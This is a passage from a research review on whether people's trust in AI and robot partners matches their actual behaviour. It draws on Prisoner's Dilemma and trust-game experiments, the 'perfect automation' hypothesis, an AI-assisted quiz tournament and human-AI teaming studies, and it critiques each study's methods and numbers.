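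Players who promised to cooperate as long as their partner did, and whose partner had not defected, kept the promise in 94% of cases with a single chat and 98% with chat before every round. But with chat before every round, players who had threatened to punish defection carried out the threat in only half of the 108 cases in which their partner had just defected.

Anwar and Georgalos interpret the first result as a sign that people feel bound even by promises they make to a machine. But the AI made almost all of these conditional promises and threats, so the figures mainly describe how reliably GPT-5.2 does what it says it will do. A person who believed these statements would have predicted its cooperation well but overestimated how harshly it would react to a defection.

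The study also cannot separate the effect of promises from that of threats, because nearly every opening chat contained both. Either could have worked by showing people that they would earn more by cooperating. If the AI plays tit for tat, a person who always cooperates earns 30 points a round, or 150 over a game of average length. A person who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later round, for a total of about 105. Someone who wants only money should therefore cooperate if they know how the AI plays, and people learned this from the chat. In the one-shot games of Wang and colleagues, people had no selfish reason to cooperate even if they knew exactly what their partner would do, which probably explains why they so often broke their agreements.

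Chatting again later would help mainly to repair a relationship, which was seldom necessary. The AI cooperated in the first round of at least 90% of games, with or without chat. Cooperation broke down in 64% of games without chat, 27% with one chat and 32% with chat before every round. The person defected first in nearly all of the breakdowns without chat, 82% of those with one chat and 95% of those with chat before every round.

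### Different strategies behind similar rates

Anwar and Georgalos also estimated what share of participants followed each of several common strategies. One of these is grim trigger, which means cooperating until the partner defects once and then defecting for the rest of the game. The main results were:

| Partner and chat | Always defect | Always cooperate | Tit for tat | Grim trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
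| **AI, no chat** | 40% | 6% | 9% | 40% |
| **AI, chat before the first round** | 2% | 14% | 8% | 56% |
| **AI, chat before every round** | 6% | 40% | 0% | 12% |
| **Human, chat before every round** | 5% | 15% | 40% | 28% |

The clearest change is in the first column, where the share of people who defected against the AI throughout fell from two in five without chat to almost none with it. People who talked to the AI only once seem to have cooperated as long as it never let them down.

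The evidence is weaker for the paper's claim that people who can chat before every round cooperate unconditionally with an AI but reciprocate with a human. Always cooperating, tit for tat and grim trigger can be told apart only after somebody defects, and in the two conditions where people talked to the AI, only about one round in six came after a defection. The 25-point difference in unconditional cooperation between AI and human partners is not quite statistically significant. In the first version's analysis of the last three games alone, the estimated share of people who always cooperated with the AI was 12%, not 40%.

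### Did people cooperate more than their partners?

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, students cooperated less often than the AI agents after an agreement, by 47 percentage points with the fair agent and 68 points with the cooperative one. Someone who believes a partner's promises too readily might instead over-cooperate. Students also cooperated less across all rounds. The fair agent cooperated in at least 79% of rounds, compared with at most 50% for students, and the cooperative agent in at least 81%, compared with at most 37%.

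Students seem unlikely to have over-cooperated even with the selfish agent, where over-cooperation was most to be expected because the agent broke 72% of its agreements. After agreeing to cooperate, students did so 7.5 percentage points less often than the agent. To over-cooperate overall, they would have had to cooperate about 30 points more often than the agent in the remaining fifth of rounds. Most of them appear to have given little weight to the agent's promises or their own.

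In the repeated games, GPT-5.2's strategy made it hard for participants to over-cooperate. A tit-for-tat player copies the other player's last move, so it cooperates exactly as often as the other player, or once more if the other player defects in the last round. Nobody can over-cooperate with a partner that follows this rule perfectly. Without chat, the AI's choices matched tit for tat in an estimated 90% of cases, so it must have cooperated about as often as the participants did, or somewhat more.

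With a single chat before the game, about 43% of the AI's play looked like grim trigger. A person who defected once against such a partner and then tried to make peace could end up cooperating more often than the AI did. But cooperation never broke down in 73% of these games, and when it did, the person had usually defected first. The results do not suggest that the AI took advantage of people's cooperation in any of the conditions.

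Over-cooperation concerns what people choose, so its absence doesn't mean that their trust was calibrated. Neither experiment asked participants what they expected their own partner to do, and both papers propose this as a next step. The question is most needed in the games without chat, where the AI nearly always cooperated in the first round and people defected in that round 42% of the time. Some of those who defected may have expected the AI to defect, and others may have expected it to cooperate and not retaliate. Both groups would have misjudged the AI, but only the first would have underestimated its cooperation in the first round. Researchers could ask participants to predict the AI's first move and its response to a defection, both before and after the chat, to see which of these beliefs the conversation corrects.

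## How expectations change when an AI partner behaves unexpectedly

An AI partner can surprise a person by cooperating more or less than they predicted. If the person learns from the surprise, their next prediction should move towards what the partner did. But a surprise can also change their willingness to cooperate without changing their prediction, or change only their questionnaire answers. Most experiments on surprises recorded choices or ratings but not predictions, so they give only indirect evidence about calibration.

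### Bots that drew more cooperation than people did

The best-known study of an AI partner that behaves better than expected dates from 2019, before people could play against capable language models. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recruited 698 people online to play at least 50 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same partner. Half played with another person. The rest played with S++, a learning algorithm that rewards cooperation, tentatively forgives lapses and punishes prolonged defection. In each half, the researchers told some participants the truth about whether their partner was a person or a bot, and told the others the opposite. This produced four groups of 160 to 188 people and let the researchers separate the effect of the bot's behavior from the effect of being told that the partner was a bot.

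The bot's behaviour raised cooperation. Averaged over partners labelled as bots and partners labelled as humans, participants cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, mainly because cooperation between humans declined over the game while cooperation with bots held steady. But the bot label lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points. Participants therefore cooperated less with correctly labelled bots than with correctly labelled humans until late in the game, when cooperation between humans had fallen to the same level.

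In the first round, when people had nothing to go on except the label, it made no detectable difference. A difference became clear in the second and third rounds, whether the partner had cooperated or defected. This timing doesn't quite fit the paper's description of the label's effect as a prior bias that experience did not undo. People seem to have responded less generously to the same move when they believed a machine had made it.

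The gap then showed no sign of narrowing over 50 rounds, but this does not prove that people failed to learn how cooperative the bots were. Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues recorded choices, and someone who has learned to expect cooperation may still decide to exploit it. The bots' behavior also changed during the game. S++ has an "aspiration level", its expected payoff from its partner, which starts at the payoff for mutual cooperation. When the partner defects, this level falls and S++ becomes less likely to attempt mutual cooperation. The level fell further when people knew they were playing a bot, because they defected more. Some participants who expected little cooperation may therefore have made their bot less cooperative, which would have made their predictions more accurate as the game went on.

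Cooperating less with the bots seems to have cost people money, since those who cooperated more tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58). Before another 190 people played, the researchers told them that the data suggested they would be better off treating the bot like a human. This group cooperated no more than people who had not received the advice.

In the partner-choice experiments, selectors came to prefer disclosed bots within ten rounds. But a selector who expects a high return has a selfish reason to invest, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma a better prediction may not lead to more cooperation.

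### Why one error might cost a machine more

Researchers who study disappointment with machines often start from the "perfect automation" idea. According to this idea, people expect machines not to make mistakes, so a single error badly violates their expectations and lowers their trust in a machine more than the same error would lower their trust in a person.

*A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes experiments in which students saw about 200 slides of terrain for three quarters of a second each and judged whether a camouflaged soldier was present. After each judgment, they saw an automated detector's answer. At the end, they chose whether to be rewarded for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for each correct answer in ten randomly chosen trials. Even among students who had just learned that the detector was far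 more accurate than they were, 81% chose their own answers.

A year later the group reported three more experiments, with nearly 275 students. In questionnaires the students favoured automated aids over human ones, but in their choices they were more likely to neglect a useful automated aid than a useful human one. To explain this, the group proposed that people have a "perfect automation" schema, a general belief that machines don't make errors, which makes the errors they do see stand out.

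Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that people are usually wary of a new human colleague and come to trust them through experience. With a machine, people tend to start with something like blind faith and lose it at the first error. Better performance can restore some trust, but not the original faith.

High expectations alone would not produce this result. Suppose someone expects a machine to be right 95% of the time and a person to be right 80% of the time, and each then makes one mistake. With the delta rule and a learning rate of 0.2, the expectation falls by 19 points for the machine, to 76%, and by 16 points for the person, to 64%. The expectation for the machine falls below the one for the person only if the machine's error also carries more weight. With a learning rate of 0.5 for the machine, for example,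 it would drop to about 48%.

Some evidence suggests that this extra weight is what matters. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* (2019) describes earlier work that split the schema into two beliefs, that automation performs very well and that it works either perfectly or not at all. The two were only weakly correlated, and only the all-or-none belief predicted how far trust fell after errors. Someone who holds that belief would underestimate a good but imperfect machine. According to *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly for this reason.

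All of this concerns competence. A target detector that misses a soldier has malfunctioned, but an AI that defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma may be working as its designers intended, so it is unclear whether the idea should apply to cooperation.

### A partner that can't deliver and a partner that won't

*Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022) compared failures of ability with failures of benevolence and integrity. Its 44 participants played a version of the trust game with either a person in another room or a NAO, a small humanoid robot on a desk nearby. In each of five rounds, the participant lent the partner between $1 and $13. The partner, who had promised a certain return, then collected boxes worth money in a virtual maze and decided how much to send back. The experimenters had recorded the partner's play in advance, so the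 human and the robot behaved identically.

The partner disappointed the participant in rounds three and four. In the ability condition, it ran into buildings and wandered into areas without boxes. In the benevolence condition, it mostly collected red boxes, whose earnings it could not share. In the integrity condition, it played well but sent back less than it had promised, for no apparent reason. Participants got the same amount back in all three conditions, so any difference between conditions had to come from the reason for the loss, not its size.

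After each round, participants rated the partner's ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability ratings fell most after failures of ability. Benevolence and integrity ratings fell by similar amounts whatever the partner had done, which suggests that participants did not clearly distinguish a partner that was unable to deliver from one that was unwilling to. Their trust showed little of what Lee and See call specificity. But the experiment had only about seven people in each combination of partner and violation, so it could have missed sizeable differences, and Alarcon and colleagues call it underpowered.

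Participants lent the human and the robot similar amounts before the first violation. Afterwards, they cut their loans to the human more than their loans to the robot, although the ratings did not differ clearly between the two partners.

Alarcon and colleagues take the larger loans to mean that participants still expected a better return from the robot than from the human. But they did not ask participants what return they expected, and participants rated the robot no more trustworthy. People may instead mind being let down by a person more than by a robot. In discussing the integrity ratings, they suggest that a robot may not seem capable of betrayal. The set-up could also have mattered, because the robot moved and talked beside the participants while the human stayed out of sight.

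Two bad rounds in a row justified the same caution with either partner, so the larger loans are not evidence of better calibration. The partner behaved well again in the fifth round, and ratings partly recovered. But participants had made their last loan before they saw this, so the experiment can't show whether their willingness to take a risk would have recovered too.

### The same mistake by a person and a robot

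Guo (2026), in *Comparing Trust Development in Human and Robot Collaboration*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, tested the perfect automation idea directly. Forty participants built figures out of blocks by following spoken instructions from a person or from Navel, a humanlike robot. In the first round the instructions were correct. In the second the teammate left out a block and then admitted the mistake. Before the third it apologised, explained what had gone wrong and promised to be more careful, and it then gave correct instructions again. Participants rated their trust after every round, with these average scores:

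| Rating and teammate | After a correct round | After the mistake | After the apology and a correct round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overall trust, human** | 5.94 | 4.63 | 5.75 |
| **Overall trust, robot** | 4.75 | 4.42 | 5.24 |
| **Competence, human** | 6.32 | 4.31 | 5.96 |
| **Competence, robot** | 6.19 | 4.39 | 5.81 |
| **Benevolence, human** | 5.39 | 5.22 | 5.58 |
| **Benevolence, robot** | 3.36 | 4.54 | 4.99 |
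| **Willingness to rely, human** | 6.10 | 4.35 | 5.70 |
| **Willingness to rely, robot** | 4.71 | 4.34 | 4.92 |

Overall trust fell by 1.3 points after the human's mistake and by only 0.3 after the robot's, the opposite of what the perfect automation idea predicts. Guo attributes this to participants' higher initial trust in the human, which gave them more trust to lose.

The separate ratings suggest a more complicated explanation. The perfect automation idea is about competence, and on that rating the two teammates started almost level and each lost about two points. Nearly all of the difference in overall trust came from the other two ratings, in roughly equal parts. Participants thought the robot cared more about them after its mistake than before. They gave this rating after the robot had taken the blame, so they were probably reacting to the admission as well as the error.

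Willingness to rely fell to the same level for both teammates. This looks like better calibration, because the two had performed identically by then. After the apology and another correct round, however, participants were again clearly more willing to rely on the human, even though both teammates still had the same record of two correct rounds and one mistake. At least one group must have been relying too much or too little, but a questionnaire score can't show which.

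Guo did not measure participants' choices, so we don't know whether they would have acted on their ratings, for instance by checking the robot's instructions more often. Friends of Guo's and a sister played the human teammate, and Guo recruited participants through personal networks. Some participants may therefore have known the person giving the instructions or had friends in common, which could have given the human teammate an advantage from the start.

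### Learning less from an AI's failures

In *Who is More Trustworthy, AI or Humans?*, Tan, Li and Wu (2025) fitted a learning model to repeated trust games to find out how people revise their expectations from round to round. Each of the 148 participants played 20 rounds with each of six partners, presented as humans or AIs. A program decided whether the partner returned an investment, using a fixed probability of 25%, 50% or 75% that participants did not know.

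At the start, participants invested in AIs about as often as in humans. As the games went on, they invested more in AIs, mainly because they were less likely to stop after a loss with an AI than after a loss with a human. After a successful investment, they treated AIs and humans alike.

The model has separate learning rates for good and bad outcomes. Neither the starting expectation nor the estimated rate for good outcomes differed between AI and human partners. The rate for bad outcomes was lower with AIs, so the same loss lowered participants' expectations of an AI less than their expectations of a human.

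Whether this makes people better calibrated depends on how the two learning rates compare. Suppose a partner returns an investment with probability $p$, and a person believes the probability is $b$. The belief settles where the average rise after good outcomes equals the average fall after bad ones:

$$p\,\alpha_{+}(1-b) = (1-p)\,\alpha_{-}\,b \qquad\text{so}\qquad b = \frac{p\,\alpha_{+}}{p\,\alpha_{+} + (1-p)\,\alpha_{-}}$$

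Here $\alpha_{+}$ is the learning rate for good outcomes and $\alpha_{-}$ the rate for bad ones. With an invented value of 0.2 for $\alpha_{+}$, beliefs would settle around these levels:

| Actual rate of return | Bad outcomes count half as much ($\alpha_{-}$ = 0.1) | Both count equally ($\alpha_{-}$ = 0.2) | Bad outcomes count double ($\alpha_{-}$ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **25%** | 40% | 25% | 14% |
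| **50%** | 67% | 50% | 33% |
| **75%** | 86% | 75% | 60% |

The second learning rate, for betrayals and failures, can be lower for AIs than for humans whether people misjudge the humans or the AIs. People who give human betrayals double weight and an AI's failures equal weight underestimate the humans but judge the AIs correctly. If they instead give betrayals equal weight and failures half weight, they overestimate the AIs and are right about the humans. The first case is plausible because the survey by Wischnewski and colleagues found that trust tends to fall faster than it rises.

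Participants appropriately reduced their investments in human partners faster when those partners returned them less often. With AI partners, the rate of return had no clear effect on how investment changed over time. This suggests that participants' trust in AI partners had poor resolution, which would be expensive with an AI that returned only one investment in four.

Not all of the extra investment has to come from beliefs. Tan and colleagues also estimated a "temperature", which describes how loosely choices follow what a person has learned, and found that it was higher with AIs. In the usual form of such models, someone who values investing at $V$ compared with not investing will invest with probability

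$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-V/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. If $V$ is −1, a person invests 27% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 38% at a temperature of 2. They keep investing in a bad partner more often, with exactly the same belief about it, perhaps because they are still exploring. But a higher temperature also makes people invest *less* in a good partner (62% instead of 73% when $V$ is +1). The researchers also fitted a separate curve to how investment changed over time, and it levelled off higher for AIs whatever the rate of return, so temperature can't be the whole explanation.

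### Blaming a language model more than a simple program

People may react differently to a machine's defection if they think it could have chosen otherwise. In *When Trust Collides* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025; a different team from the partner-choice experiments), 30 participants each played three 50-round Prisoner's Dilemma games for money. The researchers described one opponent as a human, another as an AI following rules written by programmers, and the third as a language model. All three were really GPT-4 Turbo, instructed to maximise its own score.

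Participants cooperated in 54% of rounds with the supposed human and in about 48% with each of the two AIs, a rule-based program and a language model. When asked which AI they condemned more for betraying them, 25 of the 30 chose the language model. In interviews, they tended to excuse the rule-based program because it was only carrying out fixed code. They thought of the language model as clever and able to learn, and some tried to make a good impression on it early on. One participant had resisted the temptation to defect in the last round and was angry that the language model had defected.

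Participants blamed the opponent that seemed more like a person, which is nearly the reverse of the perfect automation idea. Under that idea, the rule-based program's failures should have been more shocking because it is the more machine-like of the two. However, participants could choose only between the two AIs, so the result does not show that people blame a language model more than they would blame a human.

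Despite the stronger blame, participants cooperated as much on average with the supposed language model as with the supposed rule-based program. These averages may hide a gender difference, because men cooperated more with the language model than with the program and women did the opposite, but there were only 15 of each. Cooperation with the language model started higher than with the program and dropped sharply after about the fifteenth round. Jiang, Yang and colleagues interpret this drop as disappointment, suggesting that participants had expected a humanlike partner and cooperated less when it kept defecting.

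That may be right, but GPT-4 Turbo saw each participant's choices and could respond to them, so either side may have started the decline. If participants did expect too much at first, cooperating less would have brought their behaviour closer to what the model's choices warranted. The researchers didn't ask for predictions that could show whether participants ended up expecting too little.

The paper also reports that participants were more forgiving towards the supposed human, but its measure of forgiveness is hard to interpret. It counts the opponent's cooperative moves during a breakdown in cooperation, as a share of the rounds before both sides cooperated again. A higher score could mean that participants responded more readily to cooperative moves, as the authors intend, or that they needed more of them before cooperating again.

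### Do people still expect machines to be perfect?

The experiments that compare people and machines directly give little support to the perfect automation idea, since none found that people penalized the machine more overall for the same failure. Guo found equal losses of perceived competence, Alarcon and colleagues found larger loans to the robot after a violation, and Tan and colleagues found slower learning from an AI's failures.

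One reason is that participants did not begin with the high expectations that the idea depends on. They rated the robots no more competent than the humans, and they did not invest more in AIs at the start. Similarly, Rieger, Roesler and Manzey (2022), in *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues*, found in three experiments on loan decisions, X-ray images and industrial process control that people trusted human support more than support from an AI or a conventional decision-support system, whatever the task. People who already think of AI as fallible do not expect it to be perfect, so its first error does not overturn their expectations.

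The idea looks wrong as a general prediction of how people react when an AI partner disappoints them. It could still hold where people expect perfection, perhaps with a calculator or a navigation system. It could also hold for the minority who believe that a machine either works or doesn't, since an average over all participants can easily hide their reactions.

### When a pleasant surprise lowers trust

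People may trust an AI teammate less when it turns out better than they expected (positive disconfirmation), as well as when it turns out worse (negative disconfirmation). *Understanding the Effect of Expectation Disconfirmation on Trusting Intention in Human-AI Teams* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies expectation disconfirmation theory, which holds that people judge an experience by comparing it with what they expected.

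People's intention to trust a human teammate rose as surprises in the teammate's behavior became more positive. With an AI teammate, positive and negative surprises both lowered it, so trust was highest when the AI behaved as people had expected. The loss of trust made people less willing to work with the teammate.

A pleasant surprise may make calibration worse. People who underestimate an AI and then see it do better than expected should rely on it more, but in Cheng and colleagues' study they intended to trust it less. Perhaps the unexpectedly good behaviour showed them that they did not understand the system. In Lee and See's terms, they would then have better evidence about its performance but less confidence in its process. They might even predict more cooperation from it next time and still prefer a teammate they understand. Cheng and colleagues studied intentions, so their results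 can't show whether predictions rose or fell.

Other results suggest the opposite. In the partner-choice experiments, people came to prefer generous bots once they could identify them, and Guo's participants trusted the robot more at the end than at the start. Both groups saw the good behaviour repeatedly, and repeated behaviour stops being surprising.

How settled people's expectations are may also matter. *Using Expectation Disconfirmation Theory and Polynomial Modeling to Understand Trust in Technology* compared three settings that differed in how long people had to get used to a technology. Where the introductory period was longer, the gap between expectation and experience had a nonlinear effect on the intention to trust, so a bigger pleasant surprise did not increase that intention proportionately.

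Trust ratings can also recover over time after a bad surprise. In *The Effect of AI Teammate Ethicality on Trust Outcomes and Individual Performance*, teams of two people and a member of the research team posing as an AI carried out three missions. Unethical actions by the supposed AI lowered trust in it, but by the third mission trust had returned to its first-mission level. People may have forgiven the AI, or they may have come to expect such behaviour and stopped lowering their ratings because of it. Only in the second case would their predictions have become more accurate.

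## AI teammates in tasks with a shared goal

When a person and an AI teammate share a goal, the AI gains nothing by defecting, so the person has to predict whether it will do its part well and at the right moment. They also need to judge their own ability, because knowing the AI's accuracy doesn't tell them when to overrule it. If they are right 90% of the time and the AI is right 80% of the time, they should usually overrule it when they disagree. Carnegie Mellon University's *Human designers' dynamic confidence and decision-making with an AI teammate* describes it as common for designers to misjudge the AI's ability, their own, or both.

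The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) observes that most research on trust in teams, AI and automation assumes a shared goal. It warns that goals can still diverge when conditions change quickly or an adversary is involved. The experiments below mostly do not address this problem.

### A quiz tournament with AI on the team

Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, ran two tournaments in which 23 experienced quiz players, in nine teams, played 24 games alongside AI agents. The 16 agents ran on language models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%. Each team picked two agents. The agents had nicknames, and players knew nothing about them at first.

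In a "tossup" question, a moderator reads out clues that get easier, and the first player to buzz, human or AI, answers alone. A right answer earns ten points and a bonus question. A wrong answer bars the whole team from that question, and the team also loses five points if the moderator hasn't finished reading. Between questions, a team can mute an AI, which stops it from buzzing for the rest of the game. One agent, given a clue about a large-headed man in a colourful top hat, answered "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The correct answer was Christ, and its team muted it immediately.

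Bonus questions had three parts. For each part, the humans first agreed on their own answer. They then saw both AIs' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and gave a final answer. Muted AIs still took part in this stage.

Muting AIs and adopting their answers both show how much a team relied on them. Gor and colleagues could compare these choices with points and correct answers to tell whether a team had relied on its AIs too much or too little. But they didn't ask teams how likely each AI was to be right, so we can't compare predicted accuracy with actual accuracy.

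### When teams muted their AI

Muting rates ranged from 30% to 100%, depending on the theme of the round. The AI's recent accuracy was the best predictor of whether a team would mute it, and teams muted more on topics such as music, where the AIs were weaker. AIs were wrong on 29.4% of their buzzes and humans on 20.0%. Muting helped eight of the nine teams, which scored more than they would have with their AIs left on and got 79% of the gain possible with perfect foresight. The ninth, a strong team, muted too readily and lost points its AIs would have won.

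Teams muted the AI too late in 73% of cases, too early in 18% and at the best moment in 9%, judged against perfect foresight. That standard is too strict for treating late muting as over-reliance, as Gor and colleagues do. A team with perfect foresight would mute an AI just before its first damaging mistake, but a real team has to see some mistakes first, so even a perfectly calibrated team would usually be late.

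The early mutes are more worrying, because they came 9.8 questions too soon on average, almost half a game. Some may have been sensible decisions about an AI that then had a lucky run. But players can't see whether a muted AI's buzzing has improved, just as operators couldn't see improvement in automatic controllers they had stopped using. Gor and colleagues also report that the average mute came 3.4 questions too early, which is inconsistent with their other figures. Early mutes alone would make the average only about 1.8 questions early, and late mutes would reduce that.

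The analysis includes only tossup points. At their usual accuracy, teams earned about 25 more points from the bonus question that follows a correct answer, so muting a good AI or tolerating a bad one probably lost teams more points than these figures show.

### Missed help and wrongly accepted help

Teams adopted between 28% and 86% of AI answers on bonus questions, and this improved their accuracy. The humans' first answers were right 42.8% of the time, while a randomly chosen AI was right 59.4% of the time. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with the 77.6% they could have achieved by always copying the better AI.

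Gor and colleagues conclude that teams were slightly too cautious about accepting an AI's help. They put missed help, where a team started with a wrong answer and failed to adopt an AI's correct one, at 3.9%. They put wrongly accepted help, where a team gave up a correct answer for an AI's wrong one, at 1.7%.

These percentages correspond to about 39 missed chances out of 998 and 11 wrong switches out of 666. These totals add up to 1,664, but the dataset has only 1,440 bonus answers, and the 998 appears to include many cases in which neither AI could have helped. The accuracy figures suggest that the humans were wrong and at least one AI was right in about 550 cases, so 39 missed chances would be about 7%. All 11 wrong switches happened when the two AIs disagreed. The humans were initially right in 245 of those disagreements, so they switched wrongly in 4.5% of them. Missed help still looks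 more common than wrong switches, but the difference could be due to chance.

Most of the missed help came from confident teams, which missed 16.9% of their chances, compared with 1.1% for unsure teams. When players had no answer or little confidence in theirs, they adopted an AI's answer 96.3% of the time.

About half of the missed help came from 31 cases in which one AI repeated the team's wrong answer while the other had the right one. Teams kept the wrong answer in 20 of them. Gor and colleagues call this confirmation bias, which seems harsh because, by their counts, there were at least 183 other cases in which one AI backed the team, the other disagreed and the team was right. Sticking with an answer that one AI supports is a good rule, so even a well-calibrated team that followed it would miss some help.

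The AIs' confidence scores were little use for settling disagreements. Each agent produced them differently, so a score of 90% from one could be less reliable than 80% from another. Teams that chose between conflicting answers by confidence were right about half the time, but there were only 11 such cases.

Explanations had mixed effects. Teams were 12% more likely to abandon a wrong answer when the explanation cited specific clues from the question. But they also favoured explanations that contained quotation marks or echoed the question's wording, which were weak signs that the answer was right. Players largely overlooked a better sign, which was whether the explanation showed an understanding of the question, as rated by GPT-4o. An explanation can therefore raise trust in a wrong answer as well as a right one. Gor and colleagues didn't vary the explanations at random, so some of these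 patterns may reflect differences between the agents or the questions.

Teams showed fairly good resolution, meaning that they learned to tell good help from bad. When the AIs disagreed, the rate at which teams chose the right one rose from 27% to 75% over the tournament. Their picks also roughly followed the agents' performance. The rank correlation was 0.76 in the in-person tournament and 0.57 online, but each had only eight agents, so the online figure could be due to chance. The quiz players had an easier problem than selectors facing unlabelled bots in the partner-choice experiments, because their agents were named and they found out which answers were right.

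### Depending on each other

People who depend heavily on a teammate have more reason to notice how good it is. In *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration in Human-Machine Teams*, Verhagen, Marcu and colleagues (2024) tested whether greater dependence improves trust calibration. Eighty people each spent up to ten minutes rescuing victims in a simulated disaster area with a virtual agent called RescueBot. In one group, the person and RescueBot could do everything separately. In a second, the person rescued victims while RescueBot cleared obstacles. A third group could work jointly to save time, and a fourth had to do every job jointly.

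RescueBot also gave advice before each of three rainstorms. A participant caught without shelter lost ten points and could not move until the rain stopped. The first and third pieces of advice were right. The second was wrong, and RescueBot apologised for it. After each storm, participants learned whether the advice had been correct and then rated their trust on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Way of working | After first advice | After second advice | After third advice | Correlation of trust with accuracy |
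|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Everything separately** | 3.91 | 3.24 | 3.69 | 0.42 |
| **Different jobs** | 3.87 | 3.31 | 3.64 | 0.40 |
| **Joint work optional** | 4.19 | 3.13 | 3.53 | 0.60 |
| **Joint work required** | 4.14 | 3.01 | 3.73 | 0.69 |
| **RescueBot's accuracy so far** | 100% | 50% | 67% | – |

In the two groups that worked jointly, trust fell further after the mistake and stayed clearly below its starting level. Verhagen and colleagues interpret this lower trust, together with the higher correlations, as better calibration, because RescueBot's record had not fully recovered either.

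As with other trust questionnaires, the ratings can't show whether trust was too high or too low, because nothing suggests that participants meant "half the time" when they gave a 3 on the 1-to-5 scale. We therefore can't conclude that trust was well calibrated in the group that had to work jointly, even though its ratings convert to 79%, 50% and 68% on a scale from 0% to 100%, which is close to RescueBot's record.

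It's also unclear what people learned from the joint work. RescueBot's accuracy referred to its three weather warnings, which were the same for everyone, not to how well it cleared obstacles or carried victims. Perhaps people who worked closely with RescueBot minded its mistake more. The groups' ratings changed differently over time, but Verhagen and colleagues do not report a test of whether the correlations differ between groups.

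Participants' behaviour did not follow their ratings. The published rates imply that about 73% of participants followed the first advice, 75% the second and 85% the third, which came just after they gave RescueBot its lowest ratings. This is probably because the third advice was to take shelter, a precaution with little downside even for someone who doubts the forecast.

### Studying trust in the other direction

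A study of human-AI teamwork can measure trust and performance and still not show whether people's trust in the AI is calibrated. In *How Should an AI Trust its Human Teammates?*, Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman (2024) had 54 people fetch products in a simulated supermarket for two artificial agents. Participants could also give up, or lie by reporting that they had collected a product when they hadn't. An honest delivery earned ten points for the participant and ten for the team. A lie also earned the participant ten points but lost the team five.

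Afterwards the participants rated their *own* ability, benevolence and integrity. The researchers were studying how a machine could judge a person's trustworthiness, so they did not measure trust in the agents. The agents followed a script and had no record of success that participants could have predicted. The experiment had four versions: a plain one, one that let participants see products from further away, one that described an agent as a friend, and one that asked participants to imagine that their pay depended on their personal score. None changed how an agent explained its decisions. The data therefore can't show when trust stops matching an AI's behaviour, or whether explanations restore the match.

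A team can share a score and still have a conflict of interest, with the human tempted to put their own interests first. Centeio Jorge and colleagues found that people's trustworthiness depended mainly on their strategy and on how they weighed costs and benefits.

### The same teammate, labelled human or AI

In the economic games, people often cooperated less with a partner they knew was a machine. But *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate* (Zhang, Chong and colleagues, 2023) found that when people shared a goal with a teammate, they accepted its decisions more often if they knew it was an AI. The teammate was always an AI, either a strong or a weak one, but the researchers told some participants it was human. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary of the project, *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, the result held in both a chess puzzle and a task that involved designing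 a truss (a framework of connected bars).

In this study, acceptance was the measure of trust, and the AI's strength was the measure of its real contribution. These measures are on different scales. Frequent acceptance is wise with a strong AI but harmful with a weak one, so to judge whether trust was calibrated, a researcher would need to compare the acceptance rate with the share of decisions worth accepting. Joint performance depended on the AI's strength, and the label made no significant difference. The extra acceptance may have been too small to affect performance, or its benefits and harms may have cancelled out.

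Participants' opinions of their teammate did not match their behavior. They rated the weak AI as more competent and helpful when they believed it was human, but participants accepted fewer decisions from teammates they believed were human.

Labeling a teammate as an AI may matter more when teammates have to coordinate their movements. In *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025), teams of three shared control of a virtual reality task. In some teams, the third member was a human expert posing as an advanced AI. These teams did worse than teams of ordinary humans, even though participants rated the supposed AI as more helpful and trustworthy over time. Their growing trust may have been justified, since the teammate was an expert, but it did not raise the team's performance. The study compared ratings with team results, which also depend on how well the humans adapted,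 so it can't separate misplaced trust from poor coordination.

*AI-teaming*, a review of research on mixed teams by Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, reports that trust in AI teammates tends to fall over time because people overestimate them at first. Trust may have risen here because an expert posing as an AI disappointed people less than real systems do.

### Which findings from the games carry over

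The findings agree most clearly on learning, where people needed feedback they could link to a particular partner or type of partner. Quiz teams became better at choosing between AIs once they could see which agent had given which answer and whether it was right. Selectors in the partner-choice experiments also improved when icons let them link returns to bots or humans.

The Carnegie Mellon results fit Karpus and colleagues' view that distrust was not the main cause of the machine penalty in their games. When rejecting a machine's contribution brought no selfish gain, people were, if anything, more willing to accept it. This support is indirect because accepting a chess move requires no sacrifice from the person and does not benefit the machine.

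The evidence that people underestimate good AI partners is weaker. Quiz teams seem to have missed useful AI help more often than they accepted bad advice, but mostly when they were confident in their own answers. They may have judged the AIs correctly and overestimated themselves. To distinguish these errors, researchers would have to ask teams before each answer how likely the AI is to be right and how likely they are to be right themselves.

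In the quiz and the rescue task, no player could profit at the AI's expense, so these tasks can't test whether people exploit an AI, feel obliged to return its cooperation, or feel guilty if they don't return it. The closest equivalent to exploitation in a real team would be slacking off because the AI will do the work, but a quiz player who wants to win has little reason to do that.

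## When trusting more or less than the evidence warrants pays off

Collins and Juvina (2021), in *Trust Miscalibration Is Sometimes Necessary*, accept calibration as a general aim but argue that people sometimes do better by departing from it for a while. Someone who trusts a partner only as far as its record warrants may never give a bad partner a second chance, or may stay with a familiar partner and never try better ones. Most researchers since Lee and See, who wanted designers to aim for appropriate trust, have treated any gap between trust and trustworthiness as a fault.

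### The multi-arm trust game

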